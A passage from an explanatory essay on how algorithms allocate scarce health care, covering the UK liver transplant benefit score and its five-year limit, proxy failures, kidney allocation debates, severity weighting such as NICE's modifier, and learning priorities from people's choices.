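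Whether such cases are evidence against maximising in general, as critics often claim, depends on what went wrong. The number may have been a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. It may have measured the right thing, but maximising it may have produced results the public would not accept. Or the people made worse off may have stopped cooperating. A utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to object to a poor proxy, and can count lost cooperation as a harm. Only the second case, in which the public rejects the results of maximising a good measure, is direct evidence that people don't want the total maximised.

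### How the liver score works

Before 2018, each liver went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and the centre chose a recipient mainly by need. In 2013 a working group began looking for the system that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's answer was to offer livers by "transplant benefit", which combines how badly a patient needs a liver with how well they would do with it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues say they believe this was the first scheme to offer organs by a statistical prediction of benefit. Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, has used a measure of severity since 2006, but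 *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that this measure does not include survival after the operation.

Each time a liver becomes available, the British algorithm gives every suitable patient a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the list

The algorithm calculates each term by predicting a survival curve, which gives the patient's chance of being alive at each future date, and taking the area under the curve over the next five years. A patient certain to live five years and a patient certain to live fifty both get 5. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

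The calculation uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). Statisticians fitted the original formulas to the records of several thousand patients who joined the list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012. The score doesn't cover children or people whose livers have suddenly failed, who have separate priority, and centres still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. Those livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the period covered by NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

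### Five years or a lifetime

Two invented patients show what the five-year limit does.

| | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over five years with the transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Expected survival over five years on the list | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Score | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 30 | 9 |

The 62-year-old gets the liver, although the transplant would give them nine more years and the 30-year-old thirty. The limit removes 7.5 of the older patient's years and 29.4 of the younger patient's from the calculation, which leaves the older patient with the larger counted gain, 1.5 years against 0.6.

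The designers chose five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer ones. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the warning in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

In 2024 Attia and colleagues measured the effect by calculating scores for 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit who were ill enough to join the list, adding made-up but realistic data where the formula needed it. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, with a median of 56 in both groups on the standard British severity scale. Yet the older group's median score from the formula was 1,317 days, against 706 for the younger group. Some older patients could score high enough to expect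 an offer while still too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become critically ill before they could expect an offer.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the model's estimates of survival without a transplant. It predicted that older patients would live 263 of the next 1,826 days without one, and younger patients 861. With a transplant, the predictions were 1,599 days for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones, a difference of less than a month. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so almost every group gets an expected survival of about four and a half years after a transplant. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a new liver. The designers meant to rank patients by benefit instead of need, but their formula mainly measures need.

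Older patients may die sooner on the list than younger patients with the same blood results, but the data on this are weak. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, notes that few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have had a transplant, died or left the list by then. Patients who got a liver also tended to leave the data just as their risk was rising, which makes waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians gave extra weight to some of the remaining patients to correct for this. When they updated the formula, they filled the gap after two years with a curve estimated from other registries and known data. The model's estimate of 861 days for a typical younger patient extends beyond two years, when observations are scarce.

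As one would expect, the gap in waiting times between younger and older patients widened under the scheme. Before it, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, which cites the BBC. The article gives two figures for the gap since then, 156 days and more than 200.

### Patients with cancer

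About a fifth of the adults who joined the list in the scheme's first year had liver cancer, but for the first three years patients with the disease rarely received offers of a liver through the score. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues showed that this happened because the formula predicted longer survival on the list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it.

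The designers had fitted one model to patients with cancer and another to patients without. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways, which gave the cancer model a more favourable baseline. Each model could look sensible alone, and the absurdity appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues compare this case to an older program that predicted that asthma lowered the risk from pneumonia. It did so because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well.

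Surgeons and liver specialists defended the scheme in a letter of reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). A comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises the letter's argument that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that cancer can return if they have a transplant too early. That is a reason to make some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to a patient's record should lengthen her predicted life. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, changed the formula in October 2022.

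### Fewer deaths on the list

The defenders also argued that the scheme saved lives, and the official evaluation supports this. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not fall. On average, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Attia and colleagues accept that early deaths on the list fell and that death rates became more equal across ages.

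Later years look less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Livers also began to go to patients anywhere in the country on the day the score was introduced, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, together with a better measure of need, produced most of the improvement.

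The scheme probably reduced deaths among people waiting, which is a real achievement, though a different one from producing the most years of life.

### Why this was mainly a bad proxy

A program that really maximised life-years would have offered many of those livers to younger patients. In the invented case, it would have chosen the 30-year-old.

A longer horizon would not have put every younger patient first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not, over a much longer period than five years. The average gain in survival was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. The youngest gained less than the middle-aged partly because they survived longer without a transplant. This calculation also stops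 at a fixed date, so it leaves out the later decades in which a 25-year-old would gain most. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than the operation. Still, the results suggest that a longer horizon would remove most of the advantage the score gives to people in their sixties, and that individual patients' prospects would matter more than age alone.

The score also leaves out quality of life, which any utilitarian would count. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, describes a woman whose liver disease made her itch so badly, day and night, that she could hardly sleep or work. A patient like her can wait years because she isn't close to death.

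Narayanan and colleagues instead think that automation favours utilitarian ethics because survival is easier to calculate than what a patient deserves. No committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. Their paper quotes a liver specialist whose patients found the age gap especially unfair, since younger people were more often born with their disease and older people more often developed it through alcohol or other habits. This complaint would still apply if the forecasts were perfect, and it matches the survey evidence on blame. But the faulty proxy was already harming younger patients, and correcting it would have helped them. The liver scheme is therefore little evidence of what the public would do if blame and total benefit conflicted.

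### What the review chose

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. In a guide, the British Liver Trust asked patients to consider three possible goals: giving livers to the people most likely to die soon, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. The Trust warned that this last goal, benefit, is the hardest to measure because it requires two uncertain forecasts for each patient.

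The review's draft report recommended a score based on need that included quality of life and further clinical facts, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response by a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease. The obvious utilitarian repair would have kept benefit as the goal and extended the forecast beyond five years. The draft also recommended that the score stop using age without adjustment and that patients be able to appeal. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation, recount that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient under the existing scheme, found that no doctor could override her score. When she asked the NHS how it worked, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand.

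By December 2025 the committee had finished, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, who had co-written the letter about cancer patients, was to lead implementation of the changes with Lisa Mumford.

A need-based score may save fewer life-years, since the sickest patients may not live as long after the operation. But the old score was already mostly a measure of need, so the loss may be smaller than it seems. A utilitarian who distrusts long forecasts could also support the new score as a rule of thumb. The review therefore doesn't prove that the NHS has rejected maximisation in principle, though the NHS did stop trying to calculate the maximum.

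### Cost in place of illness

The best-known proxy failure in health care involved a commercial program that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. American health systems used it to find patients who needed extra help, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. The program ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, on the assumption that care for sicker people costs more.

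The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 18 to 47 per cent. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted both health and cost, reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

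The program was already predicting the wrong thing accurately, so better prediction would not have solved the problem. Illness is also a second-best target, because some very sick people may gain little from another appointment. A maximiser would instead target how much the extra help would improve each patient's life.

### Why trying harder can make it worse

A proxy that is useful as a rough guide can do harm when a program follows it exactly. Suppose a hospital has ten livers and a long waiting list split equally between patients like the 30-year-old and patients like the 62-year-old above. If doctors chose at random, they would give about five livers to each group, for a total score of 10.5 and a total gain of 195 years of life. A program that always picks the highest score would give all ten to the older group, which would raise the total score to 15 but reduce the total gain to 90 years.

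Nobody in this example made a mistake in carrying out the instructions. The doctors did better because they followed the score less closely.

The gap grows even when the errors in a proxy are random. Write the score as

P = V + E

where V is the true benefit, E is the error, and both are measured from their averages. If V and E are independent, follow a bell curve and vary equally, then a patient whose score is P has an expected true benefit of only P ÷ 2. The other half is luck. Let V and E each have a standard deviation of one year. The best of ten candidates will on average score about 2.2 years above the mean and really be worth 1.1. The best of a thousand will score about 4.6 and be worth 2.3. Searching a longer list has doubled the overstatement, from 1.1 years to 2.3.

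But it has also doubled the true benefit, so random error is a reason to expect disappointing results, but not to stop searching. The serious harm comes from errors that favour the same kind of patient every time, as the five-year limit does. More computing power or a longer waiting list only helps the program find those patients more reliably.

People can also change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. US prosecutors alleged that Chicago hospitals had put patients in intensive care in the 1990s to move them up the liver transplant list, and the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle its case in 2003. A stay in intensive care had been a fair sign of how urgently a patient needed a liver, but it became less reliable once it moved patients up the list.

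### Life years from transplant

An American plan for allocating kidneys had no five-year limit, so the public debate about it was closer to a debate about maximisation itself. In the late 2000s, the committee that writes the national kidney rules proposed giving weight to "life years from transplant", or LYFT. This was a patient's expected remaining life with a particular kidney minus her expected remaining life on dialysis, with each year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year.

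Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a working transplant and then five on dialysis, or 15 years on dialysis alone. Counting each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, her LYFT is (30 + 4) − 12 = 22. A 60-year-old who would live ten years with the transplant and one more on dialysis, or six years on dialysis alone, has a LYFT of (10 + 0.8) − 4.8 = 6. The rules at the time depended heavily on how long patients had waited. Simulations suggested that ranking patients by LYFT would add thousands of years of life from each year's transplants.

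Clive Grawe, the traffic engineer who spoke at the public meeting on kidneys, stood to lose his place to younger patients. Other critics said that the plan discriminated against older people and people with diabetes, and that patients could not understand the formula. The committee abandoned LYFT. In 2011 it suggested matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped that proposal after federal civil rights officials objected that it would be unlawful age discrimination. The rules that took effect in 2014 offer the best 20 per cent of kidneys first to the 20 per cent of adults who are likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still matters a great deal for most other kidneys.

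LYFT is the best example of a reasonable measure that people rejected because of who would lose by it, though some critics objected instead to its forecasts, which were only moderately accurate. Oregon's list of treatments had also combined doubtful figures with a disputed principle.

Older Americans and younger Britons each objected to a formula that put their own age group at a disadvantage. A utilitarian could reasonably treat such complaints as weak evidence about fairness, since whoever loses will complain, and most survey respondents, who have nothing at stake, favour the young to some extent. But the American critics also argued, on grounds that did not depend on their own age, that someone who has waited years for a kidney has a claim that another patient's better forecast doesn't cancel. The final rules gave that claim a good deal of weight and still kept some priority for long survival.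 Public pressure can also help the young. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that British officials raised children's priority for adult hearts.

### Regions that would do better alone

A scheme can also fail because some of those who supply the organs would be better off outside it, even if it measures benefit perfectly and persuades the public that it is fair. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models this problem mathematically, using regions that can either keep separate waiting lists or share one.

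Sharing organs helps in two ways. It moves organs from regions with plenty to regions with few, so one side gains and the other loses. It also saves organs that would go to waste because no suitable local patient is waiting when a donor dies, and using these takes nothing away from anyone. Okada cites evidence that American hospitals discard roughly a fifth of the kidneys they recover, even though the waiting lists are long.

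Each region has a participation constraint, which is the condition that its patients do at least as well in the shared system as they would on their own. In Okada's main example, some patients gain 2 units from a transplant and others gain 1. Region 1 gets one organ in each period, on average, and one new patient of each kind. Region 2 gets only a fifth of an organ, five new patients who would gain 2, and one who would gain 1. A utilitarian list offers each organ to a compatible patient who would gain 2, wherever she lives, before anyone who would gain 1. Working through Okada's formulas gives these average benefits per period:

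| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 1.06 | 0.40 | 1.46 |
| Shared list, ties decided at random | 0.40 | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| Shared list, ties decided in favour of Region 1 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 2.36 |

The shared list raises the total by more than 60 per cent. But Region 1 loses more than half of its benefit if ties are broken at random, and about a seventh even if it wins every tie. Its patients who would gain 1 almost never get an organ, because Region 2 nearly always has someone who would gain 2. If Region 1 leaves, the total falls back to 1.46.

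When the two regions have similar numbers of donors and patients, the utilitarian list makes both better off. Okada also proves that there is always a shared list that leaves every region better off than it was alone, because a shared system can copy what the regions did separately and then use the organs they wasted. That list will usually produce a smaller total than the utilitarian one.

The model has one type of organ, every patient has the same chance of being compatible, and in the main analysis everyone drops off the list at the same rate. Okada describes it as a benchmark, not a picture of any real system. The model shows that Region 1 would lose, but it doesn't show that the region would leave as a result. American hospitals have resisted wider sharing without leaving. In 2019 a group of them, mostly in the Midwest and the South, sued to stop a plan to share livers over greater distances,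 and the plan went ahead the following year. Countries that exchange organs by agreement could leave more easily.

A utilitarian who expects Region 1 to leave unless its constraint is met can accept that constraint and maximise the total within it, since a smaller gain is better than none. Some patients in Region 2 will then miss out on an organ because fewer people near them died as donors, even though it would have done them twice as much good as it does the recipient.

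## Weights, curves and limits: objectives written by hand

A designer who rejects the plain sum of gains can still give a computer program something to maximise. She can give more weight to gains for people who are badly off, or rule out some choices regardless of their total gain. The invented health authority from earlier illustrates the effect of each change. It has £6 million for one of three programmes: A saves ten people from early death and gains 200 QALYs, B relieves a disabling illness in 100 people and gains 250, and C relieves a trivial ailment in 30,000 people and gains 300.

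### Weights for severity

The simplest change multiplies each person's gain by a weight:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Each g is one person's gain in QALYs, and each w is larger the worse off that person would be without treatment. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain sum again. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a Norwegian committee's proposal to weight QALYs in the ratio 3:2:1 for people with large, middling and small health burdens.

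If the burden is large for A's patients, moderate for B's and small for C's, A scores 600, B 500 and C 300. The authority funds A, although A yields the fewest total QALYs and C the most.

Three classes are easy to explain, but the weight jumps at each boundary. A patient just inside the top class counts for 50 per cent more than an almost equally ill patient just outside it.

### A curve instead of classes

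A smooth curve avoids sharp cutoffs. For example, the designer can take the natural logarithm of each person's lifetime QALYs before adding them up. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so an extra QALY adds less to the total for someone who already has many.

| Programme | Gain per person | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 50 − ln 30 = 0.511 | 10 | 5.11 |
| B | ln 62.5 − ln 60 = 0.0408 | 100 | 4.08 |
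| C | ln 75.01 − ln 75 = 0.000133 | 30,000 | 4.00 |

The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced a more general version in 1970 to measure inequality in incomes. Applied to health, it is

W = (h₁^(1−ε) + h₂^(1−ε) + h₃^(1−ε) + …) ÷ (1 − ε)

where each h is one person's lifetime QALYs and ε (epsilon) is the inequality parameter. When ε is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm takes its place.

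A small gain to someone with h lifetime QALYs counts in proportion to 1 ÷ h^ε. If ε is 0, every QALY counts the same. If ε is 1, a QALY for someone with 30 counts 2.5 times as much as one for someone with 75, and if ε is 2, it counts 6.25 times as much. Any value above zero makes the planner a prioritarian, and as ε grows, the ranking approaches leximin. In the example, C ranks first when ε is below about 0.63 and A ranks first above that, so B never does.

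Survey answers vary too much to settle how large ε should be. In the British survey, people who would otherwise die at 60 got a weight of 1.37 relative to those who would die at 80, which implies an ε a little above 1. The median American gave the poorest fifth a weight of six to seven, which implies an ε between 8 and 9.

A programmer working with forecasts also has to choose whether to apply the curve before or after averaging the possible outcomes. Suppose a patient has an even chance of 30 or 70 lifetime QALYs. The logarithm of her average, 50, is 3.91, but the average of the two logarithms is 3.82. A program that uses the first figure evaluates her average prospects, while one that uses the second evaluates each possible outcome and will give up more to prevent the bad one. A programmer can make this choice by accident in one line of code, though it is the same choice that caused the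 disagreement about Ann and Bob's coin toss.

### When the small gains multiply

Weights and curves make trivial benefits count for less, but enough of them will always outweigh the ten lives. Under the Norwegian weights, C wins again once it serves more than 60,000 people. Under the logarithm, the threshold is only about 38,300. It rises to about 75,000 when ε is raised to 2, and to about nine million when ε is 8.5, as in the American survey.

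Leximin ranks A first whatever the numbers, because A's patients are the worst off. It would do so even if the programme gave one of them a single extra day and the other nine died. Luptakova and Voorhoeve know of no policymaker who uses leximin as a guiding principle in health.

Operations researchers measure what a rule like this costs by its "price of fairness", the share of the largest possible total that the rule gives up:

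price = (largest total − total under the rule) ÷ largest total

Choosing A over C means giving up 100 of 300 QALYs, or 33 per cent. If C could reach three million people, it would gain 30,000 QALYs, and following leximin would mean giving up more than 99 per cent of them.

Weights within a limited range can't reduce the total that much. Suppose every weight lies between 1 and 3. The winning programme's weighted score is then at most three times its unweighted total, and the programme with the largest unweighted total scores at least that total. The winner scores at least as high as that programme, so it must produce at least a third of the largest total, and the loss can't exceed two-thirds. If the highest weight is 1.7, the loss can't exceed about 41 per cent.

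With this protection, choosing A means giving up nearly all of the possible total if C can reach enough people. A designer can guarantee that no number of trivial cures will outweigh a life, or that the rule will never give up more than, say, half of the total, but not both. People who find it absurd for C to win at 60,000 patients have to decide whether they would accept any loss in the total, however large, to prevent it.

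The loss is smaller in some kinds of problem. In 2011 Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis studied people who share a divisible resource and would each get the same benefit from having all of it. They proved that making the worst-off person as well off as possible reduces the total by at most a fraction 1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)² of its maximum, where n is the number of people. This limit is 11 per cent for two people and 67 per cent for ten. The result doesn't apply to the authority's problem, because C's possible total is much larger than A's and grows with every patient.

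### Constraints inside an optimiser

Standard optimisation software lets a designer maximise one quantity subject to limits on others. A limit like the Dutch threshold for minor conditions would exclude C, and the program would then choose B, which has the larger of the two remaining totals. To get A, the designer would have to add a rule that the authority must save anyone it can from an early death.

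A large penalty is a weaker safeguard, as it was for harm done without consent. If the program subtracts 100 QALYs for each preventable death, it ranks A first only if C reaches fewer than 120,000 people.

A constraint can be partial. Suppose the authority can split its budget, and the designer requires it to save at least five of the ten dying patients. Saving five costs £3 million and gains 100 QALYs. The other £3 million goes to C and gains 150, so the total is 250, which is 17 per cent less than the 300 gained by spending the whole budget on C. Saving a sixth patient would cost another £600,000, which would gain 20 QALYs in A instead of 30 in C. Each further life saved therefore lowers the total by ten QALYs, which mathematicians call the constraint's shadow price. The authority still has to decide whether saving a life is worth losing ten QALYs, but it knows the size of the loss in advance.

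A badly designed rule can also lose more health than fairness requires. In 2013 Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis designed a points system for allocating American kidneys that met the same fairness limits as the policymakers' own proposal. In simulations it gained 8 per cent more years of life than the proposal. Loosening some of the limits raised the gain by as much as 30 per cent, and only this further gain is health given up for fairness.

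Constraints can conflict. If the authority must save all ten patients and also spend £1 million on B, the software will report that no plan satisfies both rules. Somebody then has to decide, probably in a hurry, which rule to relax.

Uncertainty causes a more basic problem for absolute limits. A rule that a program must never recommend anything that might kill a patient would forbid nearly all surgery. Designers usually allow a small probability of death instead, but a risk of one in a thousand, repeated over a million patients, means about a thousand deaths. Choosing that probability means trading harm against benefit, which the limit was supposed to avoid. Rules about consent are easier to write. A designer can remove "operate on a patient who has refused" from the list of options, so the program can't recommend it however large the predicted benefit.

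### England's severity modifier

England has the best-known severity weights in use. By default NICE counts all QALYs equally, but since 2022 its committees have been able to multiply the gains from a medicine if the disease is severe enough. They measure severity by the future health that patients lose under current treatment, compared with people of the same age and sex.

| Weight | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost |
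|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

The committee uses whichever column gives the higher weight, and discounts future years in both. Suppose a five-year-old could expect 25 discounted QALYs in normal health, and an illness halves that. She loses 12.5, which gives a weight of 1.2. A 62-year-old can expect only about 12, so he can hardly ever qualify by the number lost. If his illness leaves him with one QALY, he loses 92 per cent of his future health, which also gives a weight of 1.2. Using both measures is a compromise about age as well as severity, because only the number lost favours the young.

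Other countries measure severity differently. According to *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is*, Norway uses the number of QALYs lost, the Netherlands uses the share lost, and Sweden ranks conditions in words from "low" to "very high". The Dutch pay up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY depending on the burden of disease, equivalent to weights of 1, 2.5 and 4.

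NICE's weights narrowly favour A among the three programmes. A's patients are about to lose nearly all their future health, so their gains are multiplied by 1.7 and A scores 340, ignoring discounting. B's patients lose too little health to qualify for extra weight. C would score highest again with just over 34,000 patients.

NICE chose these weights and cut-offs to keep the average weight per decision the same as under the rule they replaced, rather than by asking the public, as *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues) explains. NICE wanted the reform to cost the health service about as much as the old rule. That rule, from 2009, favoured life-extending drugs for patients with less than about two years to live, and let NICE pay around £50,000 per QALY. *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations* (Round and Paulden, 2017) notes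 that this was 2.5 times the lower end of the standard range at the time, and that five of seven studies had found little or no public support for favouring the end of life.

By that standard the modifier worked. Of 91 decisions up to August 2024, 65 per cent had a weight of 1, 24 per cent had 1.2 and 11 per cent had 1.7. The average was 1.125, against 1.116 when Wailoo and colleagues applied the new weights to older decisions. Drug companies had complained that the modifier was helping fewer medicines than NICE had promised. These figures don't support that complaint, although four of the six people who reported them work at NICE. A conference abstract, *UPTAKE OF THE NICE SEVERITY MODIFIER*, also finds that about a third of topics qualified between 2022 and 2026, most of them cancer treatments.

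Whether the weights match public opinion is less clear. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026) reports person trade-offs from 990 people. The median value of a health gain rose with severity until patients had lost about 65 per cent of their future health, then levelled off. NICE's extra weight starts later, at 85 per cent. Respondents also gave more weight than NICE does at almost every level of severity. The drug industry has an interest in that result. Its trade association paid for an earlier report with the same title, according to pharmacy.biz's *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions*. But the levelling off fits the older interviews by Dolan and colleagues, in which people gave hardly any extra weight to the very worst states.

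NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says that a larger preference study, which could inform new weights, began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027. Until then the current multipliers remain in use, though NICE doesn't yet apply them to devices, diagnostics or digital products.

The breast cancer drug Enhertu shows how much a cut-off can matter. NICE rejected it in 2024 for patients with one form of advanced disease. Pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down* reports the makers' complaint that NICE had wrongly classed the disease as medium severity. At the top of the old price range, the medium-severity weight of 1.2 allowed £36,000 per QALY, while the high-severity weight of 1.7 would have allowed £51,000.

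In September 2026 NICE recommended the drug after all, for about 1,000 patients. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) gives two reasons, neither related to how ill the patients were. A higher price range raised the limit at a weight of 1.2 to £42,000. A new way of turning questionnaire answers into QALYs lowered the cost per QALY of cancer drugs by a median of 12 per cent in the sample that NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes.

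For very rare diseases, NICE weights the size of the benefit instead. The weight rises from 1 for a patient who gains 10 QALYs to 3 for one who gains 30. A gain of 30 QALYs for one patient therefore counts as 90, while the same gain split equally between two patients counts as 45. Most survey respondents lean towards spreading the gain across more patients. The rule may make sense as a way to pay for difficult drug development, but it is hard to defend as fairness between patients.

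### Who gains and who pays

A fair calculation that weights the health gained by patients who receive a treatment must also weight the health lost by patients who go without the care that the money would have bought. Round and Paulden consider a case where both groups have the same disease. If NICE gives that disease a weight of 2.5 and pays 2.5 times the normal price, it takes 2.5 QALYs from some patients to give one QALY to others who are just as ill. The weight is appropriate only where the patients who lose health are less severely ill than those who gain it.

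The prices NICE accepts make this worse. With a weight of 1.7, the top of the 2026 range comes to £59,500 per QALY. A QALY elsewhere in the NHS costs an estimated £13,000, so other patients lose about 4.6 QALYs for each one gained. Even a planner who wanted the largest severity-weighted total would pay no more than £22,100 per QALY if the patients who lose out had a weight of 1. Participants in a public dialogue about the modifier were surprised that NICE doesn't know which services lose out, and hearing about these losses changed their views considerably.

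Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which Richard Cookson and other health economists developed, tries to count both the gains and the losses from a health programme. The analyst divides the population into groups, often fifths ranked by deprivation, and estimates each group's lifetime health. She then estimates how much health each group would gain from the programme and lose because of the spending it displaces. Finally, she compares the distribution of lifetime health with and without the programme, often using Atkinson's formula.

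Suppose a country has a poorer half that can expect 62 lifetime QALYs and a richer half that can expect 74. A screening programme would produce 300 QALYs for the poorer half and 800 for the richer half, because richer people attend screening more often. The same money now produces 600 QALYs for the poorer half and 400 for the richer half, because poorer people use other services more. Moving the money to screening would therefore leave the poorer half with 300 fewer QALYs and the richer half with 400 more.

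The programme passes an ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis because it raises the total by 100 QALYs. Under Atkinson's formula, the loss outweighs the gain when ε is above about 1.6, because a QALY for the poorer half then counts more than 1.33 times as much as one for the richer half. A planner using the British survey about age would approve the programme, and one using the American survey about income would reject it.

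The method needs figures that health services often lack, especially on which patients lose out. NICE's manual takes a more cautious approach. It lets committees go above the usual price range for a treatment that substantially reduces health inequality, if the evidence is robust and they consider the care that other patients would lose. Committees can't use health inequality as grounds for recommending a treatment only for certain social groups.

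### What the people who use medical AI want

All these formulas assume agreement on what to measure. In interviews published in 2026, 11 clinicians who use AI in their practice and ten developers differed on what such systems should optimise. Developers gave priority to efficiency across the system, such as seeing more patients and making fewer errors. Clinicians mentioned these aims too, but also stressed the relationship between doctor and patient. A sample of 21 people is too small to show how common either view is. The disagreement would matter even if it were rare, because a program optimises only for the aims its designers put in.

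The researchers suggest a broader idea of efficiency that could include the doctor-patient relationship, and add that whether anyone acts on it will depend on hospitals' incentives. In a formula, that means giving the relationship a weight. A scheduling program would then shorten every appointment once the value assigned to seeing extra patients exceeded the value assigned to the lost conversation. A doctor who thinks she owes each patient her attention would prefer a constraint, such as a ten-minute minimum. That would better protect her time with the patient, but a doctor could still spend the ten minutes typing.

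### Whether every weight is arbitrary

A critic can fairly ask why a dying patient's QALY should count 1.7 times as much as someone else's, rather than 1.6 or 3 times. NICE says it chose 1.7 because that weight kept spending level, but this doesn't justify valuing one patient's QALY that much more than another's.

The usual reply is that a weight of 1 is also a choice. An authority that funds C has decided that four days of health are worth as much to someone with 75 good years as to someone who would otherwise die with 30. A utilitarian will answer that 1 is the only weight that values everybody's health equally. This is a good reason to start from 1 and to ask anyone who departs from it for an argument. But a prioritarian also treats people alike, since anybody who had only 30 QALYs would get the same extra weight.

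Equal weights also depend on a scale that people made. When NICE tested its new method for scoring quality of life, the measured benefit of drugs that don't extend life, for conditions other than cancer, fell by a median of 37 per cent. That is like cutting those patients' weight from 1 to 0.63, although their official weight stayed at 1. NICE warns that the estimate comes from only ten appraisals, but it still shows that a planner who refuses to choose weights accepts the ones built into the quality-of-life questionnaire.

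A designer can at least check how much the result depends on the exact weights. A beats B if its patients are weighted more than 1.25 times as heavily as B's, and it beats C if the ratio is more than 1.5. An authority that is confident the right ratio lies somewhere between 2 and 6 can therefore fund A without choosing an exact figure. NICE's two multipliers, however, give different results. A scores 340 and wins with a multiplier of 1.7, but it scores 240 and loses to C with 1.2, so the authority would have to defend a particular number or learn one from the people it serves.

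## Objectives learned from people, and the choices of language models

Few people could say exactly how much extra weight a dying patient's QALY should get, but most can say which of two patients they would treat. Preference elicitation uses choices like these to learn what people value. Respondents choose between pairs of options, and a program works out the weights that would lead to their choices.

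In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's judgements to set priorities in kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They described eight types of patient, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major illness or skin cancer in remission). 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs, and age generally mattered more to them than drinking. The researchers gave each type a score that fitted these answers, then used the scores to choose between sets of swaps that allowed the same number of transplants.

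A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = S(A) − S(B)

Here p is the probability that a respondent chooses patient A over patient B, and each S is a patient's score. If three-quarters of respondents choose A, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. A program looks for the scores that best fit all the comparisons. The scores don't show how people disagree, because a 75 per cent majority produces the same scores whether three-quarters of people are certain of A and the rest are certain of B, or everyone is unsure and has a 75 per cent chance of choosing A.

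### Asking about results instead of patients

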